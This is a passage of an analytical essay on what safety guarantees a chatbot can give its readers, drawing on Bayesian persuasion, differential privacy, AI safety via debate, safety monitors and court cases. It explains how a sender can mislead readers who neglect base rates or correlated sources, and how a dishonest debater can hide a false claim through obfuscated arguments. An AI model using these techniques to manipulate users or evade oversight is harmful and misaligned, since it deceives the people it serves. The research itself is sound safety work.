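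This answer is safe because the person asking could have guessed it. People mostly ask chatbots about things they cannot guess, although a fact that is new to Anna may be familiar to every doctor. Saeidian and colleagues allow for this difference. Under their theorem, an answer can teach a poorly informed person a great deal as long as it reveals no protected secret. This is a sensible way to decide what a database should publish, but it leaves out the main danger of medical advice. The fact that dizziness is a common side effect is general and predictable, yet it was enough to make Ben stop his tablets.

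Their guarantee also needs some assumption about where the data come from. They find that if it has to hold for every distribution of the data, the system can provide no utility, because no fact is predictable under all distributions and so every fact needs protection. They relate this to a theorem that Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved in 2011. That theorem gets its loss of usefulness by allowing every distribution, with no hint to the attacker, whereas Dwork and Naor get a similar loss from the attacker's hint, under a single distribution that everybody knows.

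The objection to contrived readers is therefore reasonable, but it is useful only with a definition of "contrived". Saeidian and colleagues could exclude the problem cases because they had a measurable property, min-entropy, that separates the facts they protect from the facts they publish. A developer who calls the worst reader contrived needs a comparable property of people to state in advance which functions she leaves out of the class.

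## The case for a restricted class of readers

A developer who wants to leave contrived readers out of a guarantee has to say in advance which readers it covers. In the total variation argument, Anna's added benefit could not exceed the harm limit $e$ because the unrestricted class contains a reader whose harm matches her benefit after every reply. A useful class must therefore include readers who are harmed in the ways real people are, but exclude any reader whose harm separates the useful replies from silence as sharply as Anna's benefit does. If a good answer raises Anna's well-being by 0.7 and does nobody in the class more than 0.005 of extra harm, the system can give it every time and stay within a harm limit of 0.01, and Anna gains the full 0.7.

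Readers in such a class may react terribly to thousands of other texts, as long as some useful answer leaves them about as safe as no answer would. Ben can belong to it if some wording helps Anna without leading him to stop his tablets. A class becomes useless when every helpful wording harms some member.

In encryption, the key separates the intended receiver from the attackers. Anyone who speaks the language can understand a chatbot's answer, so something else has to distinguish Anna from the dangerous readers.

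### Why a limit on computation fails

Suppose the developer borrows the cryptographers' limit and covers only readers who can do a moderate amount of computation. Anna asks the chatbot how many tablets to take, and she takes the number it gives. Another reader takes ten times as many. This requires only one extra multiplication, so the limit doesn't exclude that reader.

The same argument applies to any useful text. Whatever procedure Anna follows to benefit from an answer, somebody could follow it and replace the last step with a harmful act, using about as much computation. A class that limits only computation and includes everyone as capable as Anna therefore also includes a reader whose harm matches her benefit, so the limit $e$ caps what she can gain.

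In general, the limit on readers has to concern what they believe, how they judge or what they do. A stricter limit on computation would not help, because it would exclude Anna along with her dangerous double. If no efficient reader could tell the chatbot's answers from silence, Anna could not either. Computation might matter for the few texts that are easy to use well but take a lot of work to misuse, although a reader can give that work to a computer.

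### Readers who follow Bayes' rule

Economists have studied readers who strictly follow Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far a person with an interest in a decision can influence a decision-maker who knows about that interest. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. Both initially put that probability at 30 per cent. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full results.

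If the prosecutor runs no investigation, the judge always acquits. If he runs a perfect one, she convicts only the 30 per cent who are guilty. He can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When it points to guilt, the judge works out that the probability that the defendant is guilty is 30 out of 60, or exactly 50 per cent, and convicts. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

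The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60 per cent of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to her belief before it, a condition they call Bayes plausibility. If she put the probability of guilt at 50 per cent or more in over 60 per cent of cases, her average belief would exceed the 30 per cent she started with.

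The same reasoning gives a limit for any claim. If a reader gives a claim the probability $p$ and acts on it once her belief reaches $t$, then

$$\Pr[\text{her belief reaches } t] \le \frac{p}{t}.$$

If a reader gives 1 per cent credence to a harmful claim, such as that bleach cures infections, and would act on it once her credence reached 50 per cent, text can move her to act at most $0.01/0.5$, or 2 per cent, of the time. This limit holds for any text, including one written by a system far cleverer than she is. Since she wouldn't act on the claim if she received no text, text raises her chance of acting on it by at most 2 percentage points.

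The 2 per cent is an average over the cases in which the claim is true and those in which it is false, weighted by her own credence. Falsehoods do worse than the average suggests. By Bayes' rule, a message can lift her to $t$ only if it is sufficiently more likely when the claim is true, so

$$\Pr[\text{her belief reaches } t \mid \text{claim false}] \le \frac{p\,(1-t)}{t\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 1\%.$$

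If the claim is true, there is no such limit, and good evidence can convince her every time. Anna can therefore learn a surprising truth, while a deceiver has little chance of convincing her of an equally surprising falsehood. This separation, which a limit on computation could not provide, is the strongest defence of the Bayesian reader class.

The limit also does not weaken as a conversation grows longer. A series of messages has the same effect on a Bayesian reader as one message with the same content, so the 2 per cent limit applies to a thousand exchanges as well as to one.

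But the limit depends on the credence and the threshold. A reader who gives a false claim 1 per cent credence and would act at 5 per cent, perhaps because inaction seems dangerous, may act on it up to $0.01/0.05$, or 20 per cent, of the time. Ben already feels dizzy, so he may think it 30 per cent likely that his tablets are making him ill. If he would stop taking them at 50 per cent, the limit is 60 per cent, as it was for the judge. There are also many harmful claims. If a reader gives 1 per cent credence to each of 50 of them and would act at 50 per cent, the separate limits add up to 100 per cent, so they don't limit the chance that she acts on at least one. And because true claims face no limit, restricting the class of readers offers no protection against a poisoner who learns which plants are deadly.

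The derivation also assumes that the reader knows how the sender chooses messages. In the courtroom, the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and he cannot alter or conceal the result. A chatbot's user seldom knows how often it would have made the same statement if the statement were false. Suppose she believes that the chatbot recommends a remedy a thousand times more often when the remedy works than when it doesn't. One recommendation then takes her from 1 per cent to

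$$\frac{1000}{1000+99} \approx 91\%.$$

If the chatbot in fact recommends the remedy whether or not it works, it convinces her every time. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she starts from a wrong belief about the chatbot.

### Readers who make mistakes with probabilities

Real people also misapply Bayes' rule. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, De Clippel and Zhang (2022) studied how such mistakes change a persuader's best strategy, and extended Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to a large class of updating rules. Under these rules, a reader behaves as though she first worked out the correct probability and then distorted it in a way that depends on her earlier belief.

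Some distortions destroy the limit. One widely used model, which the economist David Grether published in 1980, works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of the evidence})^{\beta}.$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. A Bayesian has $\alpha = \beta = 1$. A reader with $\alpha$ below 1 gives too little weight to what she believed before. Psychologists and economists have observed this mistake, called base-rate neglect, in laboratories.

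*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) shows what a patient sender can do with such a reader. If $\alpha$ is one half, a message that contains no information replaces her odds with their square root. A reader who starts at 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99, and five empty messages take her to about 9, 24, 36, 43 and 46 per cent. The sixth message is a statement that the sender always makes if the claim is true and makes 93 per cent of the time if it is false. This weak evidence is enough to bring her to 50 per cent. A false claim therefore succeeds 93 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a Bayesian reader. With enough empty messages, the sender's success approaches certainty from any starting belief below one half.

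Kobayashi considers this outcome unnatural in some contexts and suggests limiting the number of messages or choosing a different model of the reader. That seems right, since repeated uninformative messages would lead few people to believe in bleach. Still, a developer who relies on the Bayesian limit has to explain why a mild version of the effect won't occur over a long conversation.

Readers who react too little to evidence are not safe either. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a conservative Bayesian, whose new belief lies between her old one and the correct one. If she moves 40 per cent of the way each time and starts with a 1 per cent belief in a defendant's guilt, even conclusive evidence takes her only to about 41 per cent. No single message can then make her act if she needs to be 50 per cent sure, but repeating the evidence takes her to 64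 per cent. Evidence of innocence also never makes her rule out guilt completely, so a prosecutor who gets the wrong result can carry on investigating. Azrieli and Das nevertheless find that the sender's power over such readers remains limited, however many messages he uses.

A sender's power to mislead has no limit if readers mistake related sources for independent ones. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin consider a reader who understands how reliable each source is but assumes the sources are independent. In their example, the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, and a sender wants the reader to be at least two-thirds confident of the wrong one. With a single message, the sender manages this a third of the time.

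With three sources, the sender can fool the reader half the time. Suppose the true answer is yes. Half the time the sender makes all three sources say yes, and the other half he makes one say yes and two say no. Each source is then right two-thirds of the time, as the reader believes. But she treats the sources as independent, so when two say no, one of them cancels the yes and the other leaves her two-thirds confident of no. With ten sources the sender can fool her two-thirds of the time, and as the number grows, he can make her believe anything he likes. Levy and colleagues call this a worst case because the sender controls all the sources and the reader notices no connection between them.

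Repetition alone can badly mislead a reader. If a source always asserts a claim when it is true and half the time when it is false, one assertion doubles the odds that the claim is true. A reader who starts at 1 per cent, sees the same assertion in seven places and counts it as seven independent pieces of evidence multiplies her odds by 128 and ends at 56 per cent. People who put a question to several chatbots that learned from the same web pages may be making this mistake.

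A developer could respond by widening the class to include a stated amount of error. Suppose it covers readers who respect their earlier beliefs ($\alpha = 1$) but overreact to evidence with a $\beta$ of up to 2. To lift such a reader from 1 to 50 per cent, a message must be at least $\sqrt{99}$, or about ten, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The chance of success is about 10 per cent for a false claim and 11 per cent overall. Kobayashi proves that the timing of messages makes no difference to what a sender can achieve with these readers, so the 11 per cent also holds for long conversations. The readers have a property called divisibility, which means that one who takes in two pieces of evidence one after the other reaches the same belief as if she had taken them in together.

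The Bayesian class gives a clear guarantee with a real gap between truth and falsehood, but it leaves out people who undoubtedly exist. The wider class includes some of them, with a weaker guarantee. For readers who neglect base rates or connections between sources, no percentage can be guaranteed unless the developer also limits the number of messages. Experiments are needed to measure how large all these errors are in real conversations.

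### A judge who can check small steps

Readers can also be restricted by what they can judge correctly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone. Each system tries to win. If one makes a false claim, the other can point to the part that is wrong, and the dispute narrows until the judge can settle it by checking one small point.

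The mathematical version replaces the judge with a computer that can do only short calculations. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, such a judge can correctly decide every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a game on a very large board that ends after a moderate number of moves. Checking every line of play would take the judge far too long. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, both perfectly, the judge only has to look at the final position.

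The debaters in this proof may be far more capable than the judge, and one of them may be dishonest, so the proof guarantees, as in cryptography, that no dishonest strategy beats the honest one. In the early version, the honest debater needed enormous computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps in the size of the problem, even if the dishonest one takes exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly.

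A dishonest debater can still exploit a problem that is hard for both sides. Suppose he claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and divides the claim into a million smaller ones, each stating that the number has no divisor in a certain range. His opponent can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal a divisor. To say which of the million claims is false, she would have to factor the number, which is as hard as finding the private key in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. If she picks a range at random, she may have only one chance in a million of exposing him.

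*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and aims to reduce it with computational indistinguishability, the idea behind the encryption game. The opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the false part. Her estimates need only be good enough that the other debater, whose computing power is also limited, cannot tell them from the truth and so cannot exploit their errors.

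Debate's strongest attraction is that the judge can be weak. The developer only has to assume that people answer short, simple questions correctly, not that they see through clever arguments. All the proofs need this assumption because they treat human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the protocol consults but does not check. At the time of writing, Irving and colleagues had run only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and they considered debate in ordinary language only a proposal until someone tested it with human judges.

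Even a perfect judge would not remove the danger to Ben and Carla, because the theorems guarantee a correct verdict, and the answer that misled them both was correct. Developers could hold a debate on whether the answer would harm a reader like Ben. It would narrow to small questions about what Ben would conclude from a particular sentence, and the judge might be no better than anyone else at answering them.

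### Readers who keep a rule

A developer can assume that readers take one particular precaution, rather than that they reason well. For example, the class could contain every reader who never starts, stops or changes a medicine without checking with a pharmacist, however strange they are in other respects. These readers closely resemble Basin and colleagues' rule-based humans, who may know nothing about a login protocol but type their password only on their own phone.

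Suppose the pharmacist approves a dangerous change once in 200 cases. Then the chance that the chatbot's answer leads a reader to make a dangerous change is at most 0.005, whatever the chatbot writes and however the reader misunderstands it. That is within a limit of 0.01, so the chatbot can always answer. Anna loses almost nothing, since the pharmacist approves the changes that help her. Ben asks whether he should stop his tablets, and the pharmacist tells him not to.

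This guarantee requires no theory of how people form beliefs, which is a great advantage over the Bayesian class. It depends on an action that others can observe, teach and encourage. The pharmacist also has information that the chatbot and the reader may lack, such as a list of Ben's other medicines.

The main objection is that people forget. If a reader skips the check with probability $s$ and may come to full harm whenever she does, the limit becomes

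$$s + (1-s) \times 0.005.$$

If she forgets one time in ten, this is about 0.10. To stay within 0.01, she can forget at most about once in 200 times, as rarely as the pharmacist errs. A text can also make her more likely to forget. A chatbot that sounds certain, or mentions that pharmacies are closed on Sundays, might persuade her to go ahead without asking. The definition of the class excludes this possibility by assuming that its members keep the rule whatever they read.

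A rule also protects people only from the actions it names. Carla ignores the dizziness from her ulcer but doesn't change her medicine, so the rule gives her no reason to see the pharmacist. The developer could add a rule that anyone who feels dizzy must see a doctor, but then the chatbot's answer would be little use to Anna, who wanted to know whether she needed one. Rules can't easily prevent harm by omission, because a reader who does nothing gives nobody an occasion to check.

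### Limits that depend on what the reader knows

The rules so far apply to every conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac, who gave the example of the child with a metal bowl, let the limit on human behaviour change as a conversation goes on. They take the idea from engineers who design collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. Such a system has to work whatever the other pilot does, but the engineers consider only manoeuvres that the aircraft's thrust and wings allow.

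For a person, Bajcsy and Fisac call the set of possible actions the predictive action bound,

$$a^{H} \in \hat{\mathcal A}^{H}(z^{AI}),$$

where $a^{H}$ is the person's action and $z^{AI}$ is the AI's internal state, its current representation of the conversation and the world. Because the set depends on that state, a designer can leave out a harmful act only when, as far as the AI can tell, the person knows the consequences.

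This makes the class depend partly on what the system writes. Until Ben has read that stopping his tablets suddenly is dangerous, the set includes stopping them, so the chatbot has to guard against it. Once the chatbot has explained the danger, a designer may treat stopping as reckless and remove it from the set. The chatbot can then answer Ben, because the warning makes the answer safe under the model.

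A safety filter would put this into practice with a fallback policy, designed only to avoid disaster, and a monitor, which checks whether the fallback could still keep the person safe after the AI's next intended message. The filter replaces the message only if the fallback could not, so it leaves most ordinary answers unchanged. Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem for any such filter: if the monitor correctly classifies the starting state as safe, then no behaviour within the bound can bring the AI into a state that it assesses as a possible failure.

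The guarantee thus concerns the AI's assessment of the person. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish this from what actually happens, since someone may be hurt without the AI noticing. The narrower set is safe only if the AI is right about what people know. If Ben skipped the sentence about stopping suddenly, but the chatbot's internal state represents him as having understood it, the model excludes the very action he takes.

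Designers also need a way to choose the set. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model for many different ways a person might respond. That could reveal dangers that no designer had thought of, but no sample of responses can rule out further dangers. They expect that, for the foreseeable future, such methods will support only statistical assurances, which are weaker than the guarantees available in other branches of engineering and leave room for very rare disasters.

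### The readers that courts use

Courts have long had to decide how much foolishness or weakness a writer should expect. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) normally judges a trader's conduct by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If the trader addresses a particular group, such as teenagers, the standard is the average member of that group. Courts also use the average member of a group as the standard if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group made especially vulnerable by age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this.

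This reader class has several advantages. It doesn't require anyone to predict how a particular person will think, it includes more vulnerable readers when a trader should have them in mind, and judges have applied it to many kinds of text that its drafters never imagined. The directive concerns people's decisions as customers, so it may not cover Ben's decision about his tablets, but a developer could adopt the same standard for medical answers.

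A standard based on the average reader leaves some people unprotected by design. An answer that is safe for the average reader but misleads one person in a thousand would mislead 100,000 of 100 million users. A developer could instead specify a set of probability distributions over reader populations and limit the average harm under each, but this would still allow great harm to a few people. The directive's preamble also states that the average consumer test is not statistical, so judges decide for themselves how such a person would typically react. A developer therefore cannot compute the boundary of the class before a court has set it.

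Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers individuals as well as groups. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, even unintentionally, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But a plain answer about side effects is not a manipulative technique and doesn't exploit Ben's illness, so the article doesn't protect weak readers from misreading honest text.

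In negligence law, judges ask whether the writer took the care a reasonable person would have taken and whether the reader behaved reasonably. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Another page of the site correctly said that he could not. The airline argued that he should have checked, but a tribunal in British Columbia held that he had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another, and awarded him compensation. A reasonable reader, by the tribunal's standard, does not routinely check what a chatbot says.

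A judge in the US state of Georgia reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement, and the host sued for defamation. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, and he soon found out that the story was untrue. The two decisions concern different laws and different countries, but together they show how much the standard of a reasonable reader depends on what the actual reader knew and was warned about.

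Vulnerability was more prominent in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of negligence and defective design to go ahead. The judge had to assume at that stage that the mother's factual allegations were true, so the ruling did not settle whether the company was at fault. But the judge did reject the idea that such a claim must fail at the outset because the chatbot caused harm by influencing a reader.

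Under the thin-skull rule in negligence law, someone who carelessly injures another person must pay for the whole injury, even if an unusual weakness made it far worse than anyone could have foreseen. In the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn triggered a cancer to which he was already prone, and his employer had to pay for his death. The rule applies only after a court has found carelessness, so it increases the amount of harm that counts without widening the class of people a writer must plan for.

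Ben's case could therefore go either way. If a court decided that a careful developer would have warned readers not to stop their tablets suddenly, his heart disease would not reduce his compensation. If it found the answer reasonable without that warning, he would get nothing for his heart attack. Cryptographers leave out attackers with unlimited computing power because they believe nobody has it, but judges know that readers like Ben exist. When judges leave such readers out of the standard, they decide that those readers must bear their own losses.

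## The case for a relative guarantee that holds for any reader

A guarantee can cover readers like Ben if it is weaker than a guarantee of safety. It can limit how much one particular thing adds to a harm without limiting the total harm. Computer scientists took this approach with databases after Dwork and Naor proved that a useful database cannot, in general, stop every reader from learning a secret about somebody.

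### One record more or less

Dwork and Smith (2009) argue in *Differential Privacy for Statistics* that a data curator should answer only for the difference that a person's record makes. They draw this conclusion from the example of Terry Gross, whose height a published average could reveal even without her record. They compare the risk to a person whose record is in the database with the risk to the same person if it is not. A release that keeps these two risks close has differential privacy.

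The definition concerns a procedure $K$ that turns a database into published output with the help of random numbers. Two databases $x$ and $x'$ are neighbours if they are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. The procedure gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for all neighbours $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[K(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[K(x') \in S].$$

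Suppose a hospital asks Dora whether it may include her record in its statistics. She fears that an insurer will read them and refuse to cover her. If the risk of a refusal is 1 per cent without her record and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then including the record raises the risk to at most

$$0.01 \times e^{0.1} \approx 0.01105,$$

or about 1.105 per cent. Dwork and Smith regard the choice of $\varepsilon$ as a social question, and they tend to think of values such as 0.01, 0.1 or sometimes about 1.

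The usual way to meet the definition is to add a random error to the true answer. If the hospital publishes how many of its patients smoke, one record changes the true count by at most 1. The curator draws the error from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error of size $z$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon z}$. Moving the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires.

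With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the error has a standard deviation of about 14 patients, however large the hospital is. Among 50,000 patients, that shifts the smoking rate by about 0.03 percentage points, so the figure remains useful. On a ward of 40, the same error would make the figure worthless. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, points out that the errors therefore distort statistics about minorities the most.

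The definition limits a ratio instead of a difference, which protects patients in cases where a limit on the difference would not. Suppose the hospital picks one of its 50,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's whole record. Dora's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by only about 1 in 50,000, which would satisfy a strict limit on total variation distance. Yet, as Dwork and Smith observe, there is always a victim. Differential privacy forbids this method because the probability of publishing Dora's record is 1 in 50,000 if the hospital has it and zero if it does not, and no multiple of zero is that large.

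### Every reader, whatever they already know

The inequality holds for every set $S$, and this is what allows the reader to be arbitrary. Let $S$ contain all the outputs that would lead the insurer to turn Dora down. The insurer may decide by careful statistics, by prejudice or by astrology, but each method is a function $r$ from outputs to actions, so for every action $a$,

$$\Pr[r(K(x)) = a] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[r(K(x')) = a].$$

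Later processing only replaces one function with another, so the same limit applies to whatever a firm does with the figures after buying them from the insurer. This is true even if the firm has a better computer and combines the figures with a newly leaked list of patients, because the proof does not restrict anyone's computing power or auxiliary information.

An insider's hint can still expose Dora, for instance by linking her diabetes to whether more than a fifth of the patients smoke. But the published smoking rate would almost certainly have exposed her even if her record had been left out, so the hospital has kept its promise.

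Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, put this in terms of beliefs. Suppose two insurers start with the same beliefs and see the same published figure. One knows that the hospital used Dora's real record, and the other knows that the hospital replaced it with a default entry. Both update by Bayes' rule. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that, whatever the insurers believed at the start, the probabilities they give to any statement about the patients after updating differ by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, this limit is about 0.105, so if the second insurer thinks it 30 per cent likely that Dora has diabetes, the first puts the probability between about 19 and 41 per cent.

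They also give an example of what the promise leaves out. A study finds that smoking causes lung disease, and an insurer that had not known this raises its premiums for smokers. Alice, a smoker, now pays more, but she would have even if she had stayed out of the study.

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) describes the guarantee as a limit on the causal effect of one person's record. In the paper's example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect the survey's result through both her own record and Byron's, so their effect may be twice as large as the limit for one record. The effect of Ada's record alone stays within the limit, however closely she and Byron are related. In medical-trial terms, differential privacy limits a relative risk, which is the risk with some exposure divided by the risk without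 it.

The guarantee compares databases that differ by one record, not the full database with an empty one, which would correspond to publishing nothing. A group of $k$ records can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 for 100 records, and for all 50,000 it is too large to rule anything out. The patients can therefore determine the published rate together, while each of them has little effect on it alone. This difference lets the hospital inform doctors about the population while protecting Dora's record, much as a key in encryption lets the intended reader learn a message while keeping it from an adversary.

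### The cost of repeated releases

Dwork and Smith state that if a curator answers $q$ questions, each with $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, the answers together have $q\varepsilon$-differential privacy, even if the person asking chooses each question based on earlier answers. After ten answers at 0.1 each, Dora's 1 per cent risk could rise to $0.01 \times e^{1}$, or 2.7 per cent. By the 47th answer, the limit on her risk exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. A curator who expects ten questions can keep the total at 0.1 by giving each an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, but the typical error then grows from 14 patients to 141.

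This is a drawback, but many other methods give no total limit. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes two hospitals that publish discharge records with names removed and ages and postcodes blurred, so that every patient matches several records. An employer knows that a 28-year-old employee has visited both hospitals. The employee matches four records at one and six at the other, and AIDS is the only illness that appears in both sets of records. Each hospital met its own standard, and neither knew what the other would publish. If both had used differential privacy, their limits would have added up without any coordination.

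NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to judge. In 2025 it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues.

### A neighbouring case for text

To make a similar promise about text, a developer has to decide whose interests the promise protects, which risk is the baseline, and what corresponds to the neighbouring database.

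*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) supplies all three for copyright. The protected interest is the copyright in one work, such as a poem. The neighbouring case is a model trained without the poem, and the baseline is the chance that this model would write something very similar by accident. A model is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt, every event is at most $2^k$ times as likely as it would be under the neighbouring model. If the neighbouring model would reproduce the poem with probability $10^{-30}$ and $k$ is 2, the real model does so with probability at most $4 \times 10^{-30}$.

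Vyas and colleagues showed how to build such a model with any training method. The developer splits the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, then trains a model on each half. The developer then combines the two models so that the result favours text that both are likely to produce. The more similar the two models' output probabilities are, the smaller $k$ can be.

Their limit applies to one prompt at a time. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a near access-free model can still let a user extract a work word for word, by leaking $k$ bits with every prompt. At 2 bits a prompt, a poem of 1,000 bits would take 500 prompts. If the developer instead trains the model with differential privacy, the finished model is the output $K(x)$ and every conversation with it is later processing, so the privacy guarantee holds for any number of prompts.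 Cohen derives a copyright guarantee from this, provided that no copyrighted work contributes more than one item to the training data.

In both cases the reader benefits, and the promise protects someone else. Ben's case is different because the same general fact that helped Anna harmed him. Thousands of documents mention that dizziness is a common side effect, so a model trained without any single one of them would give the same answer, and Ben would still stop his tablets. He is like Alice, whose premium went up because of a study she might not have joined.

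One could choose another neighbour, such as the same chatbot without its information about Ben. Limiting the difference between the two would restrict how far the chatbot could exploit information about his fears or habits, and the limit would hold whatever sort of reader he was. But it would also restrict tailored help. A chatbot with information about Ben's heart disease ought to warn him far more insistently than it warns Anna, and this guarantee would prevent that.

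### Silence or a search engine as the baseline

If no natural neighbour exists, the developer can choose a baseline directly. Silence is the worst choice for a relative guarantee. It gives every other reply a probability of zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero, so a system held to that baseline can never answer. By contrast, the limit on added harm in the total variation argument allowed an answer one time in a hundred.

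A search engine is a more realistic baseline, since most people with a question would otherwise look it up. But it hardly helps when readers are unrestricted, because by the same total variation argument, the chatbot would have to give roughly the same replies as the search engine, with roughly the same probabilities.

The remaining option is to compare real people, and researchers have done this for one serious kind of harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could use to make a dangerous virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for building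 a virus from its genetic sequence, and the assessors did not know who was in which group.

Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The measured addition from the models was therefore slightly negative, at −1.4 percentage points. The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with both a large reduction in the success rate and more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

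Other results leaned towards the group with language models. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and more members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

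Even a precise version of this trial would not give a worst-case bound. Suppose the models turned one participant from certain failure to certain success and made no difference to the other 76. The group's success rate would rise by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. If the models helped some people and confused others, the effects could also cancel out in the average. Nobody can tell which participants the models helped, because each person took part under only one of the two conditions. And a trial of volunteers, four-fifths of them undergraduates, cannot show how much the models would help a trained chemist who wanted to cause harm. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

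The measured addition also depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, but gave them problems to solve at a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices' answers to virology questions are easier to improve than their laboratory work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource for that work.

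Both experiments used 2025 models, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026. Newer models may add more. The baseline is also changing, because search engines now show AI summaries by default, and both teams had to keep their control groups away from them. If developers compare each new model with whatever people already use, and each is allowed to add 10 per cent to the risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6.

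### Human writing or other models as the baseline

Ordinary human writing is a baseline that answers questions, varies its wording and changes more slowly than search engines do. If a system gave every possible reply with at most $c$ times the probability that human writers would give it, no reader's expected harm could exceed $c$ times the expected harm from human replies. This would hold for Ben, Carla and every function in the unrestricted class. But nobody can calculate how likely people are to write a given paragraph, and that probability depends on whether the people are pharmacists or strangers on a forum.

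Language models do calculate such probabilities, so they can serve as baselines for one another. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes that a developer has several models and believes that $s$ of them are safe, but doesn't know which.

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it draft a reply.
2. Ask every model how probable it finds that reply.
3. Take the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities and divide it by the average of them all. Release the reply with this probability.
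4. Otherwise start again. After $R$ failed rounds, give no answer.

Suppose there are three models and $s$ is 2. If they assign a reply probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, it passes with probability $0.0105/0.011$, or about 95 per cent. If a corrupted model assigns a reply a probability of 0.5 while the other two assign it 0.010 and 0.012, the reply passes only about 6 per cent of the time.

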